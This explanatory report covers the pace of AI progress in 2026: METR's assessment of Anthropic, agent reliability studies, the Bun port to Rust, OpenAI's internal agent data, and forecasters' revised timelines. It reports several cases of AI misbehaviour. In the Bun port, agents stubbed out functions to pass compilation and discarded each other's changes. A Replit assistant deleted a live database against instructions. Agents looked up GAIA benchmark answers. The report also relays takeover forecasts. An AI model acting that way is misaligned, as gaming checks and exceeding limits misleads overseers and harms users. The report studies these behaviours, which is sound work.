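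Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies speed up, which would increase the risks METR was worried about. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

METR has some independence from the company. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that it is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it free access to their models. Its staff also initially thought a marked acceleration would be surprising, because research has diminishing returns and depends on growth in computing power. Most of those who worked on the assessment came to believe in the acceleration, though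 they still disagreed among themselves.

The main measurement compares how fast AECI scores grew before and after October 2025. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, so Anthropic's models gained about as much on benchmarks in one year as they had in the previous two. Overall, METR thinks the rate of progress on well-specified tasks had about doubled by October 2026, compared with March 2024 to October 2025, but it would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

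METR also found no bottleneck likely to stop progress over the next 12 months, whether in algorithms, data or computing power for training and experiments. But it has little confidence in this result, because new information changed its view of the bottlenecks several times during the assessment. *Quickly, There’s No Time*, by thezvi, describes how several forecasters shortened their timelines in response to the assessment.

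### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

METR thinks AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration by October 2026. Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) gives an estimate of about 80%. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9, then without AI, Anthropic would have improved about 1.2 times as fast as before.

METR is confident that training compute did not start growing faster, so better research is the most likely source of the extra progress. The rest of the public evidence comes from Anthropic's staff. The Indian Express reports that those using the company's best internal model said they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, twice the figure they had given a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5.

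Such answers are poor measurements, as METR's first trial with programmers showed. In May, METR (2026) had also criticised Anthropic's use of a staff survey, in a review of the company's February risk report. It objected to the small sample and the framing of the questions, and concluded that the survey gave little evidence about overall risk. In November, METR treated similar answers only as consistent with a doubled pace.

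Twelve times the productivity could produce only twice the progress, because experiments still take time and scarce chips to run, and each improvement is harder to find than the last.

The amount of code merged is a less subjective measure. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024. METR researcher Thomas Kwa (2026) argues that this implies each researcher's total output more than doubled, if a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025. He says all the standard economic models he tried give this result, but that others at METR disagree and only Claude has checked his mathematics.

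A simple formula shows why eight times the code might mean only about twice the research:

R = C^a × W^(1 − a)

Here R is research output, C is code, W is all other work, and a is how much code matters. If C rises eightfold while W stays the same, R rises by a factor of 8^a, which is 2 if a is one third and about 1.5 if a is one fifth. The result also depends on the assumption about quality, since the kind of needlessly long code Karpathy complained about would raise C without adding research.

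AI's contribution also grew over time. METR believes other causes probably played a large role in the acceleration of late 2025. Staff told METR that AI still helped mainly as an assistant and rarely made research contributions on its own. One researcher METR interviewed preferred an explanation that did not involve AI, but Anthropic redacted it.

### Catching up and growing inputs

METR's rate depends on how one draws the trend. dprkay had Claude redraw METR's graph with different assumptions.

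| Assumption | Later rate compared with earlier rate |
|---|---|
| No jump, and a faster rate from October 2025 (METR) | 1.9 times |
| A jump at Mythos Preview, and a faster rate from then on | 1.63 times |
| A jump at Mythos Preview, and a faster rate ten weeks later | 1.69 times |

Allowing for a jump therefore reduces the estimated acceleration but doesn't eliminate it. dprkay suspects that the pace was about 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026 and reached double the old one only recently. These estimates are based on a small number of models with wide error bars, and he acknowledges that the pattern might be noise.

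A larger model could still explain the jump despite METR's finding about training compute, because the trend in training compute already rises steeply and a larger model need not break it. A company could also train some models with less compute than the trend predicts, then return to the trend with a large one. dprkay considers this possible for Anthropic, with Mythos Preview on the trend and the later Opus 4.7 and 4.8 well below it. The public data are not enough to determine whether a larger model explains the jump.

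Naam accepts that Anthropic accelerated, but thinks much of the change came from closing the gap with its competitors. A company that is behind can copy known methods, so it improves faster than the leaders until it catches up. METR likewise says its estimate may be too high, partly because Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 was unusually slow, and it lists possible reasons for that slow growth.

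Anthropic was only slightly behind OpenAI, which limits how much of its acceleration catching up can explain. In autumn 2025, Anthropic's best released model scored 148 on Epoch's index and OpenAI's scored 151. dprkay uses a recent trend of about 29 points a year on Anthropic's internal index (AECI), which implies about 15 points a year before the acceleration. If the two indexes have similar scales, Anthropic gained about 14 more points in a year than at its old pace, and closing the gap accounts for only about three of them. The rest would require either unreleased Anthropic models well ahead of everyone else's released ones, or an internal index that scores Anthropic's own models too highly.

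Unreleased models could also explain why growth in Epoch's index did not speed up in 2026, since Epoch mostly measures what companies release. Another possibility is that Anthropic trains its models more directly for the tests in its own index. But METR also mentions that growth in the AECI has sometimes understated how quickly the models' practical effects were growing.

One fast-growing company can make AI revenue growth appear to accelerate. Benjamin Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* finds that AI revenue grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and at an annualised rate of 8 times in early 2026. But Anthropic had long been growing much faster than OpenAI and was becoming a larger part of the total. Suppose one company earns $90 million and triples its revenue every year, while another earns $10 million and grows tenfold every year. Their combined revenue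 grows 3.7 times in the first year, 4.9 times in the second and 6.9 times in the third, although neither company's growth rate has changed.

Todd's figures might also reflect a real acceleration, because Anthropic grew at an 81-fold annualised rate in the first three months of 2026. He considered the following months a better test, since a company with most of the market can no longer grow mainly by taking customers from rivals.

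The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano offer a different explanation. According to Naam, they find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, and they leave open how much came from AI. This is compatible with METR's result on training compute, because a company can also spend more on staff, data and experiments. Two of the 11 researchers METR quotes mentioned hiring, and one called it the biggest factor.

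The two explanations also overlap, because agents are an input that companies pay for. *Research acceleration*, an update OpenAI published in November 2026, values the median OpenAI researcher's use of agents in October at $2,400 a day at the prices customers pay, 62% more than in September. If agents make research faster only because a company runs far more of them each month, the acceleration is due both to AI and to a growing input. It could end when the company can no longer afford to increase its use of agents at the same pace.

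### Tasks that are harder to check

METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, which Chan and Huamani describe in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* as tasks that a program or language model can grade. Progress on messier work might have sped up less. Newsroom America reports that in its November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff found none of them useful. This result shows poor performance on one kind of task, but it does not measure how fast that performance is improving.

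OpenAI has published one of the few series on real work. By its estimate, agents' success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Fitting METR's curve through the two results for each month gives a rough time horizon:

| Month | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
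| March 2026 | About 50 minutes | About 13 minutes |
| October 2026 | About 2 hours 15 minutes | About 16 minutes |

The calculation treats the two groups of tasks as if they took 2.8 and 5.7 hours, and the 80% horizons lie far outside the range of the data. Still, it shows how observers can disagree about the same results, since the horizon doubled about every five months at 50% success but hardly changed at 80%. Naam stresses the 80% result. He puts that horizon at about 16 minutes after allowing for ambiguous or impossible tasks, and finds that it grew much more slowly between June and October than had been forecast from METR's data.

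Researchers may have given agents harder work as the models improved, which would hide some of the progress. The series also starts in 2026, so it cannot show whether agents were improving more slowly before then.

### When the trend bent

The strongest evidence is for a speedup around 2024, when METR's time horizons and Epoch's index, which both cover models from several companies, began rising faster. A second speedup, at Anthropic, is plausible but less certain. METR compares the periods before and after October 2025, which does not prove that the rate changed that month. If AI-assisted research is the main cause, most of the effect should have come later, because researchers first had to learn to use the new agents and then use them to help train new models.

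Neither date matches what users noticed. The 2024 change came more than a year before programmers began to rely on agents. The change at Anthropic is visible mainly in models that came after Opus 4.5, so it cannot explain why Opus 4.5 seemed so much more useful. Agents may instead have become good enough to help with research in late 2025, which then made Anthropic's models improve faster.

The faster pace since 2024 helps explain why agents crossed the threshold when they did. On METR's original tasks, the longest horizon was nine minutes between November 2023 and May 2024, and it reached 289 minutes with Opus 4.5, an increase of five doublings. At the old pace of one doubling every seven months, agents would have reached 289 minutes between October 2026 and April 2027, about a year or more after programmers say agents began to work.

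## 2026: what agents complete and where they still fail

Neither rising test scores nor the size of a job is a good guide to what agents can finish in practice. In May 2026, agents completed a software project that might have taken a small team a year, but in October they failed more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks OpenAI's researchers gave them.

### The port of Bun

AI agents translated Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code outside a web browser, from the programming language Zig into Rust. Bun had 535,496 lines of code, not counting comments, and users download it more than 22 million times a month. Sumner, who created Bun, supervised the agents alone and merged the result after 11 days, according to his *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026). He thinks three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year.

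Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, so Sumner was describing his own employer's model, a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5. The estimate of a year is only his opinion, but outsiders can check that the port is in use. Claude Code runs on Bun, and Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust source files inside the installed program. He concluded that the port was running on millions of devices.

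Sumner wanted to change languages because of bugs in how Bun handled memory. Zig requires programmers to release memory by hand, and Bun leaked memory where its programmers had forgotten to do this and crashed where they had done it twice. Rust releases most memory automatically. Its compiler, which turns source code into a runnable program, also rejects many such mistakes.

Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express the Zig code's patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a guide for the other agents. He tried the method on three files before starting on all 1,448. For each file, one copy of Claude wrote the translation, two others reviewed it, and another applied the corrections. The reviewers had instructions to look for mistakes and saw the new code without its author's reasoning. In one case, a reviewer caught an error in code that compiled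 and looked plausible. The code passed a block of memory to a library that would release it later, but also released it immediately, so the library would have used memory that had already been released and then released it again.

At the busiest times, 64 copies of Claude worked at once and wrote about 1,300 lines a minute. None of the code worked at first. The compiler reported about 16,000 errors, which the agents divided up and fixed. They then ran Bun's tests, repaired what failed and ran the tests again. Two days after the first full run, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23.

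Few projects suit agents so well. The old program served as a complete specification, so nobody had to decide what the new one should do. Bun's developers had written its tests in TypeScript, which was neither version's language, so the same tests, with over a million checks, worked on both. The work also split easily into small pieces. Three engineer-years are about 6,000 hours, or four hours per file and less than an hour for each of the 6,502 commits. The agents therefore did thousands of short tasks, and the compiler, reviewers and tests caught most errors before they could accumulate.

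The agents still needed supervision. When Sumner asked them to make every part of the program compile, they replaced faulty functions with stubs, which compile but don't do the work. They also wrote long comments to justify workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within a few hours. Earlier, agents sharing a folder had run commands that set aside or discarded one another's changes. In each case, he corrected the agents' instructions instead of fixing the code by hand.

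The finished port passed every test on all six platforms, but it introduced 19 known regressions, faults the old version did not have. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In another case, an agent left a temporary value in place, which cut the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000. Some real projects exceeded the new limit. Sumner's team has fixed all 19 regressions, and the new version also fixes 128 bugs from the last Zig version. The port cost about $165,000 at list prices, or roughly $27 per hour of human work in his estimate.

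Google says agents are also helping it move projects of more than 800,000 lines to Rust, according to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon explained*. This suggests Bun was not a unique case, although Google's work is still in progress.

### How reliable agents became

When the agents that ported Bun made mistakes, checks usually caught them. An agent that works without such checks has to be reliable on its own. Rabanser and colleagues based their reliability score on practice in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The score averages consistency, robustness and predictability (how well an agent's stated confidence matches its results). Consistency covers an agent's steps and use of resources as well as the outcome. A fourth part, safety, measures how often an agent breaks rules and how much harm it does. They report it separately because an average could hide rare but disastrous failures.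 They cite a coding assistant from the company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions not to.

Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* lists scores for all 15 agents in the study. The averages below are for the five least accurate agents and the five most accurate.

| Measure | Five least accurate | Five most accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 33% | 77% |
| Consistency | 0.73 | 0.79 |
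| Robustness | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Predictability | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Overall reliability | 0.73 | 0.85 |

The most accurate agents succeed more than twice as often, but their reliability score is only 0.12 higher. This is partly because robustness makes up a third of the score, and even the weakest agents are already close to the maximum of 1 for it. Predictability accounts for about 70% of the 0.12 difference.

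The small gain in consistency understates how much less often outcomes vary. A task scores 1 for consistent outcomes if all five of an agent's runs agree, 0.36 if four agree and 0.04 if only three do. The average scores for this part of consistency imply that the least accurate agents had mixed results on 30% to 45% of tasks, compared with 19% to 29% for the most accurate agents. That is a substantial improvement, but a user would still see different outcomes on at least about one task in five.

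Better predictability helps users less than the scores suggest. The measure is

P = 1 − average of (c − y)²

where c is the agent's stated confidence, from 0 to 1, and y is 1 if it succeeded and 0 if it failed. An agent that solved 77% of its tasks and always stated 77% confidence would score 0.82, slightly more than the five most accurate agents average. Such an agent would know its overall success rate but could not tell its good results from its bad ones. The real agents can do this only a little. Given one success and one failure, they were more confident about the success roughly two times in three, while guessing would be right half the time. Users of these agents therefore still have to check most of the results.

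Agents handled broken tools better than rephrased requests, such as "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription". Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest this is because larger models have more ways to solve a task. In the customer service tests, the latest models broke far fewer rules than older ones, but charging or refunding the wrong amount remained the most common violation.

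Princeton also corrected two problems in its own tests. The original formula scored a task zero for consistency unless all five runs had the same outcome, which could have hidden gradual improvement. Agents could also look up the answers to GAIA's questions in a file the testers had left accessible or on websites with copies of the benchmark. Earlier scores on GAIA's public questions may therefore be too high.

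After the corrections, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were still no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors. This is good evidence that reliability lagged behind accuracy on these two benchmarks. But the study used only one harness per benchmark and did not include GPT-6 Astra or any Claude model after Opus 4.7.

### From clean tests to real work

Both of Princeton's benchmarks use tasks that a program can score, and these tasks, like METR's, are tidier than most work. Lee adds that real tasks are often connected to other tasks, that goals may change along the way, and that people may disagree about whether the result is good. The Bun port was enormous, but it had almost none of these complications.

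By autumn 2026, agents did well on clean programming tests. Gemini 4 Argon scored 77.9% on DeepSWE and GPT-6 Astra scored 65.5% on FrontierSWE, both tests of long software tasks, according to Business Today. The best automation rate on the Remote Labor Index, which uses freelance projects, was far lower, at 15.8%. These scores don't show how much the messiness of real work matters, because the tests also differ in subject, difficulty and grading. Records of agents doing one company's ordinary work avoid some of these problems.

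### Agents at work inside OpenAI

OpenAI has published two reports on how its researchers use agents. In the first, from September 2026, OpenAI grouped tasks by how long a person would probably need to do them and used an AI classifier to judge whether the agent had succeeded. OpenAI excluded tasks whose outcome was uncertain, so the measure probably misses some of the messiest work, where success is hardest to establish.

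Agents' success rates generally rose between January and July, but people often had to help. A researcher intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. OpenAI nevertheless announced that it had built an "automated research intern", by which it meant a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

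That claim is about what agents can do with guidance, and it can be true even if they often fail. The November report put agents' unaided success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks at 46% in October. Extending the curve fitted to that month's results gives about an 18% chance of success on a task of three working days. This extrapolation is rough, but it shows how an agent could sometimes complete several days' work and still be unreliable on most tasks of that length.

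Success also depended heavily on the kind of work. The table combines figures from OpenAI's summary, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

| Kind of work | Agents' success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
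| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and evaluate models | 29% |
| Writing the software that runs finished models | 25% |

Writing software comes last, although agents first became useful in programming. Automatic tests evidently do not make every programming job easy. Task length may explain some of the difference, since watching a training run could take a person much less time than writing complex software.

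The differences also make the trend harder to interpret. OpenAI reported in September that researchers were using agents much more for monitoring and technical help, which top the table. If a group of tasks contained only monitoring (79% success) and writing software to run models (25%), raising monitoring's share from 10% to 39% would raise overall success from 30% to 46% without any improvement in the agents. OpenAI acknowledges that changes in what researchers delegate may explain part of the gain, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). But researchers also began to delegate longer and higher-level tasks, which would have lowered the success rate, so the net effect is unknown.

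Between May and October, agents' combined working time rose from about 4 hours to about 46 hours per researcher per day. By mid-October, more than two thirds of researchers sometimes ran at least four agents at once, and more than a tenth ran at least 16. Spending by the heaviest users reached about $23,000 a day at list prices. These numbers measure how much work agents attempted, and much of it may have been wasted.

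OpenAI also asked its researchers how much they valued agents. In a survey of 101 staff, iXBT reports, the typical respondent would have given up 40% of their team's headcount for three months to keep using agents. In another survey, 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the newest internal model to working with a mid-career engineer and a 2024 model. Both questions were hypothetical, and OpenAI sells the product. Staff also changed their behaviour, which is more convincing evidence. In 2026, fewer people attended the regular sessions that several teams held to help colleagues with technical problems, and one team stopped holding them.

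Agents contributed much less to deciding what to work on. Researchers credited people with all the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, although models helped carry them out. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 18 November, and some researchers said they developed ideas for it in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. According to Infobae, one said his idea began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Staff also complained that agents had poor research judgement and that seemingly finished work could contain mistakes that took a lot of effort to correct.

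### Minutes or hours

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam argues that this kind of data contradicts METR's chart and the forecasts based on it. He estimates that the 80% time horizon is 16 minutes at OpenAI and about nine minutes at Google DeepMind, which published a similar chart of its internal work when it released Gemini 4 Argon.

Naam used the relationship between time horizons and scores on Epoch's index to estimate the horizons that METR's tests would imply. His estimates are roughly nine hours, which is 33 times the OpenAI figure, and roughly six hours, which is 41 times the Google figure. He adds that the original *AI 2027* scenario was too high by a factor of more than 100.

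The 16-minute figure includes an adjustment in the agents' favour to account for unclear or impossible requests and faulty tools. If these problems make 10% of tasks impossible to complete, even a perfect agent will succeed only 90% of the time. An agent that completes 80% of the feasible tasks will then have a recorded success rate of 72%, so its 80% horizon is the task length at which the recorded rate is 72%.

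This assumption makes a large difference. The curve fitted to OpenAI's October results gives an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes without any adjustment, and about 30 minutes if 10% of the tasks are assumed to be faulty. The match between the unadjusted 16 minutes and Naam's adjusted figure is therefore a coincidence. Naam says his overall conclusions change little under different assumptions, which is plausible for a 33-fold gap, but the 16-minute figure could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

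The main reply is that METR's times and the companies' may not be comparable, because METR timed people new to the code, while a company's researchers know their own systems. Naam accepts that an expert could be up to ten times as fast, but points out that the gaps are larger than that. Dividing them by ten leaves factors of 3.3 and 4.1, or seven to eight months of progress if horizons double every four months.

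In METR's own comparison, maintainers were 5 to 18 times as fast as contractors. Adjusting for this would reduce the gap with OpenAI to a factor of two to seven, which measurement error could explain. Lee notes that METR's confidence interval for the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, and Naam's comparison involves newer models that METR has not measured well.

This reply depends on whose time OpenAI estimated. OpenAI describes it only as the time a human would take. The different units explain most of the gap if that human is an expert on OpenAI's systems, but almost none of it if the human is a newcomer to them.

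The choice of unit also does not affect the doubling time, so it cannot explain slow growth. Naam's stronger argument is therefore that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew slowly between June and October. But an 80% horizon can stay flat while agents improve. In March, agents were 57% as likely to complete a four-to-eight-hour task as a two-to-four-hour one, and by October they were 76% as likely. Agents had improved more on the longer tasks, which flattens the fitted curve and holds the 80% horizon down.

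Unclear requests and broken tools could also limit success on short tasks, however capable the model is, while success on long tasks still has room to rise. These failures matter to anyone who needs a correct result every time, whatever their cause, but they do not show that the models themselves were improving slowly.

### Whether the gap is closing

Agents probably improved at real work in 2026. OpenAI's success rates rose steeply, and its researchers chose to delegate more. The best score on the Remote Labor Index also rose, though the conditions changed. It is less clear whether agents improved as fast on messy work as on clean tests.

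No existing measurement can settle this. Princeton gives every model the same tasks, but those tasks are clean. OpenAI records real work, but the tasks change every month, an AI judges the results, and at least the first report left out uncertain outcomes. Google has published data for only one period, which cannot show a trend. Even if scores had risen by more percentage points on clean tasks than on messy ones, the difference would be hard to interpret, because a gain from 10% to 20% may represent more or less progress than one from 70% to 80%.

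A better test would give several generations of agents the same messy jobs, with the same harness and budget, and ask experts to judge the work without knowing which agent did it. Such a test would be expensive, since the experts might need hours to find the mistakes in a single result. To make it fair, researchers would also have to fix the goal, script the behaviour of any other people involved and agree in advance on what counts as success, and each of these steps would remove some of the messiness they wanted to test.

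## 2026: how forecasters revised their expectations

Forecasters who had moved their dates later in 2025 began moving them earlier again within months. The AI Futures Project did so three times in 2026, by about a year and a half in April, slightly in August, and by up to three years in November. Other forecasters barely changed their dates or moved them later. Some of these forecasters don't actually disagree, because they were predicting different things.

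The AI Futures Project forecasts three milestones beyond the Automated Coder, an AI that could replace a company's entire coding staff. A company has a Superhuman AI Researcher once it would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which the group also calls AGI, matches top human experts at virtually all intellectual tasks. The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* defines superintelligence as an AI much better than the best humans at virtually all such tasks.

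### April: faster growth in time horizons

In April, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their medians for TED-AI also moved about a year and a half earlier. The AI Futures Project had released its forecasting model only a few months before, and most of the change came from new inputs.

The forecasters switched to METR's revised tasks and added results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. They had estimated that time horizons were doubling every 5.5 months. Kokotajlo now shortened this to 4 months and Lifland to 4.5. Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo so much that he lowered his guess of the 80% time horizon an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one.

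A rough calculation shows how much each change matters. Suppose the 80% horizon starts at one hour and a working year has 2,000 hours. Reaching the old requirement of three years takes 12.6 doublings, or 69 months at the old pace. Reaching the new requirement of one year takes 11 doublings, or 44 months at Kokotajlo's new pace. The shorter doubling time accounts for about 19 months of the 25-month reduction, and the lower requirement for about six. The full model does not assume a constant doubling time, so its dates moved by less.

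The doubling time estimate is based on measurements of several models, although METR's values for the newest ones were very uncertain. The lower requirement is a personal judgement, because nobody has seen an Automated Coder whose time horizon could be measured.

Kokotajlo and Lifland gave some weight to evidence from outside the tests. Claude Code was earning more than $2.5 billion a year by early February, nine months after its release. Some researchers at AI companies also kept saying that AI would soon automate AI research, earlier than the two forecasters expected. The forecasters gave these predictions only a little weight, because many other researchers expected automation to come later.

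A commenter on the AI Futures Project's update, who appears to be Ryan Greenblatt, first gave early 2031 as his median for the full automation of AI research, with a 25% chance by about mid-2028. After thinking it over, he lengthened his timelines slightly and said his views were not very stable on reflection. A change of a few months in one person's median therefore means little, but the April changes were several times larger.

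### August: estimating the speed-up from AI

The dates moved only slightly in August, but the reasoning behind them changed more. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged it was unclear what time horizon an Automated Coder would have, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They added two other ways of predicting when an Automated Coder would arrive, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on coding uplift, which is how much faster AI makes a company's software engineers.

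They prefer the method based on uplift. An uplift of 2 means that engineers work twice as fast as they would without AI, so the extra speed is the uplift minus 1. If this extra speed doubles every d months, the wait for an Automated Coder is

months = d × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1))

where u is the uplift today and U is the uplift that an Automated Coder would provide. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. The extra speed then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. That gives May 2028.

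Estimates of today's uplift vary widely. METR's second trial with programmers implies an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR considers too low. Greenblatt privately estimated 1.7 for AI research work as a whole. Anthropic's staff gave an average estimate of 4 in an internal survey in April. The table applies the formula to each estimate, assuming an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder.

| Uplift in August 2026 | Arrival if the extra speed doubles every 3.5 months | Arrival if it doubles every 5 months |
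|---|---|---|
| 1.2 (METR's trial, upper value) | July 2028 | May 2029 |
| 1.7 (Greenblatt) | January 2028 | August 2028 |
| 2 (Kokotajlo) | November 2027 | May 2028 |
| 4 (Anthropic's survey) | May 2027 | September 2027 |

The shorter doubling time also comes from Anthropic's surveys, in which the reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The extra speed therefore grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthened this to 3.5 months because Mythos Preview was well above Anthropic's usual trend. They conceded that staff probably exaggerate how much AI helps them, but argued that the doubling time would be wrong only if the exaggeration were growing. Kokotajlo still chose five months, partly out of respect for Lifland and Greenblatt, who thought uplift was growing more slowly.

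For the revenue method, the forecasters noted that the leading company's revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on Epoch's index, then guessed how much a company would be earning when it first had an Automated Coder. Kokotajlo was struck that the horizon, uplift and revenue methods all gave him nearly the same date. But he had chosen the numbers for all three, and the forecasters admitted that they might unconsciously have chosen values that confirmed what they already believed.

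The three forecasters adjusted the model's results. Lifland moved his dates later to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and a possible shortage of training data. Brendan Halstead thought the model was too confident, and lowered its 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60%. All three said their forecasts assume that AI develops as fast as is technically possible, so a later date would not prove them wrong if governments or companies deliberately slowed it down.

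### Grading *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project also compares events with its own scenario, *AI 2027*. According to Astral Codex Ten's summary, *Introducing AI 2027*, agents in the scenario improve gradually until 2027, when coding agents speed up AI research enough to bring superintelligence by early 2028.

On 12 February 2026, the AI Futures Project estimated that events were moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace. If that continued, an Automated Coder would arrive in 2028. But the estimate averaged very different measures. Second Thoughts pointed out that, by the forecasters' own estimate, the speed-up from AI was only 17% of what they had predicted for that point. The average was much higher mainly because of benchmark scores and data-centre construction. Revenue had reached 80% of the prediction, and one of the scenario's writers later replied that it had since overtaken the prediction.

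By August the estimated pace had risen to between 70% and 90%, depending on which measures they included and how they combined them. Kokotajlo used 75%, which would mean an Automated Coder in mid-2027, whereas 60% would have meant early 2028. He gave this little weight in his own forecast, moving his date only one month earlier.

Lifland and colleagues also graded the scenario's story. They thought the part about early 2026, titled "Coding Automation", was very accurate, but the part about mid-2026 was less so. In the scenario, China's government combined the country's AI projects into one, but there was no sign that this had happened. The leading American company in the scenario was also protected against criminal hackers and disloyal employees. The forecasters doubted that OpenAI or Anthropic had this level of protection, since they could not yet secure themselves against their own AI agents.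 Their largest error was in predicting public attention to AI, though they wondered if they had chosen a poor survey to measure it.

In November they judged that reality was five months ahead of the scenario. This grade covered only how much AI speeds up AI research, which in February had been the measure furthest behind the prediction. They had also replaced their own guess with an estimate based on METR's work. Because the November grade measures something different from the earlier two, the three grades do not form a trend, and the change does not mean that AI progress leapt forward in three months.

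### November: METR's assessment of Anthropic

The forecasters responded five days after METR published its assessment on 5 November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote that they all now thought a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slowed development. Previously, Lifland's median had been about 2030, and Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The forecasters also gave TED-AI, which could automate all white-collar work, a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028.

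They based this mostly on one number, METR's measurement that progress at Anthropic had accelerated to 1.9 times its old pace. If AI caused 80% of that acceleration, AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast. Making each researcher 1.7 times as productive would speed up progress much less, because researchers would still have to wait for experiments.

Their August model had given this less than a 4% chance of happening by November, even with Kokotajlo's parameters. They now used several methods to work out what it implied.

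| Method | Arrival of a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in speed-up per point on Epoch's index | July or December 2027 |
| A simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson | Sometime in 2027 |
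| August model, keeping only the runs that match a speed-up of 1.7 | February 2027 |

The forecasters treat research taste, the ability to choose which ideas and experiments are worth pursuing, as the main thing humans still contribute to AI research. In August Halstead had already cited preliminary results in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts on tests of research taste with checkable answers.

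The last method simulates thousands of futures and keeps only those in which AI speeds up progress by 1.7 times in November 2026. In the median remaining future, a Superhuman AI Researcher arrives three months after the forecasters published. The date is later if the futures must also show a speed-up of 1.2 times in May, because those that match both figures typically have slower growth than those that match the November figure alone.

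Most of the methods point to 2027, but nearly all of them rely on data from Anthropic, whether through METR's estimate, the company's staff surveys or its figures on automation. If Anthropic is unusual, or if METR misjudged it, most of the dates are wrong in the same direction.

Keeping only the runs that match a measurement also treats the measurement as certain, but METR would not have been surprised by an overall multiple of 1.3. Suppose METR would report such a large acceleration 80% of the time if it were real and 10% of the time if it were not. A forecaster who started with a 4% chance that it was real should then move to 25%, and one who started at 20% should move to 67%. These error rates are invented, but they show that the report alone justifies a confident forecast only for someone who thinks the original 4% was too low.

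There was some reason to think so, since Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 about six weeks before METR's report. Lifland and colleagues looked for errors in their model that might explain the surprise, but their analysis was preliminary and they reached no firm conclusion.

### Other reactions to the assessment

Ajeya Cotra of METR thought the acceleration had already passed a threshold Anthropic had set for itself. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the company had promised stronger security and monitoring by the time AI was compressing two years of progress into one. In August Anthropic had said it had not reached this point. Cotra also said, as quoted in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), that some of the evidence naively implied extreme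 superintelligence within a year. But she agreed that the debate most needed more and better evidence.

She had revised her expectations earlier that year too, when she wrote *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* in response to Opus 4.6's results.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher on OpenAI's board, made the most alarming prediction. Speaking for himself, he saw a reasonable chance that a disaster within six months would kill very large numbers of people or overthrow the government. According to thezvi, he thought AI could take over within 6 to 12 months, and he called for a pause in development. Mother Jones describes a date as early as May 2027 as an outlier even among people who worry about such risks, most of whom thought the extreme risks were a few years away.

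Dwarkesh Patel, who had expected slow progress because AI could not learn on the job, also revised his views after the report. Benjamin Todd extrapolated from Anthropic's internal data and concluded that Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027, and that nearly full automation was plausible by the end of that year. thezvi notes that this result matches those of other methods, although several of them also use Anthropic's data.

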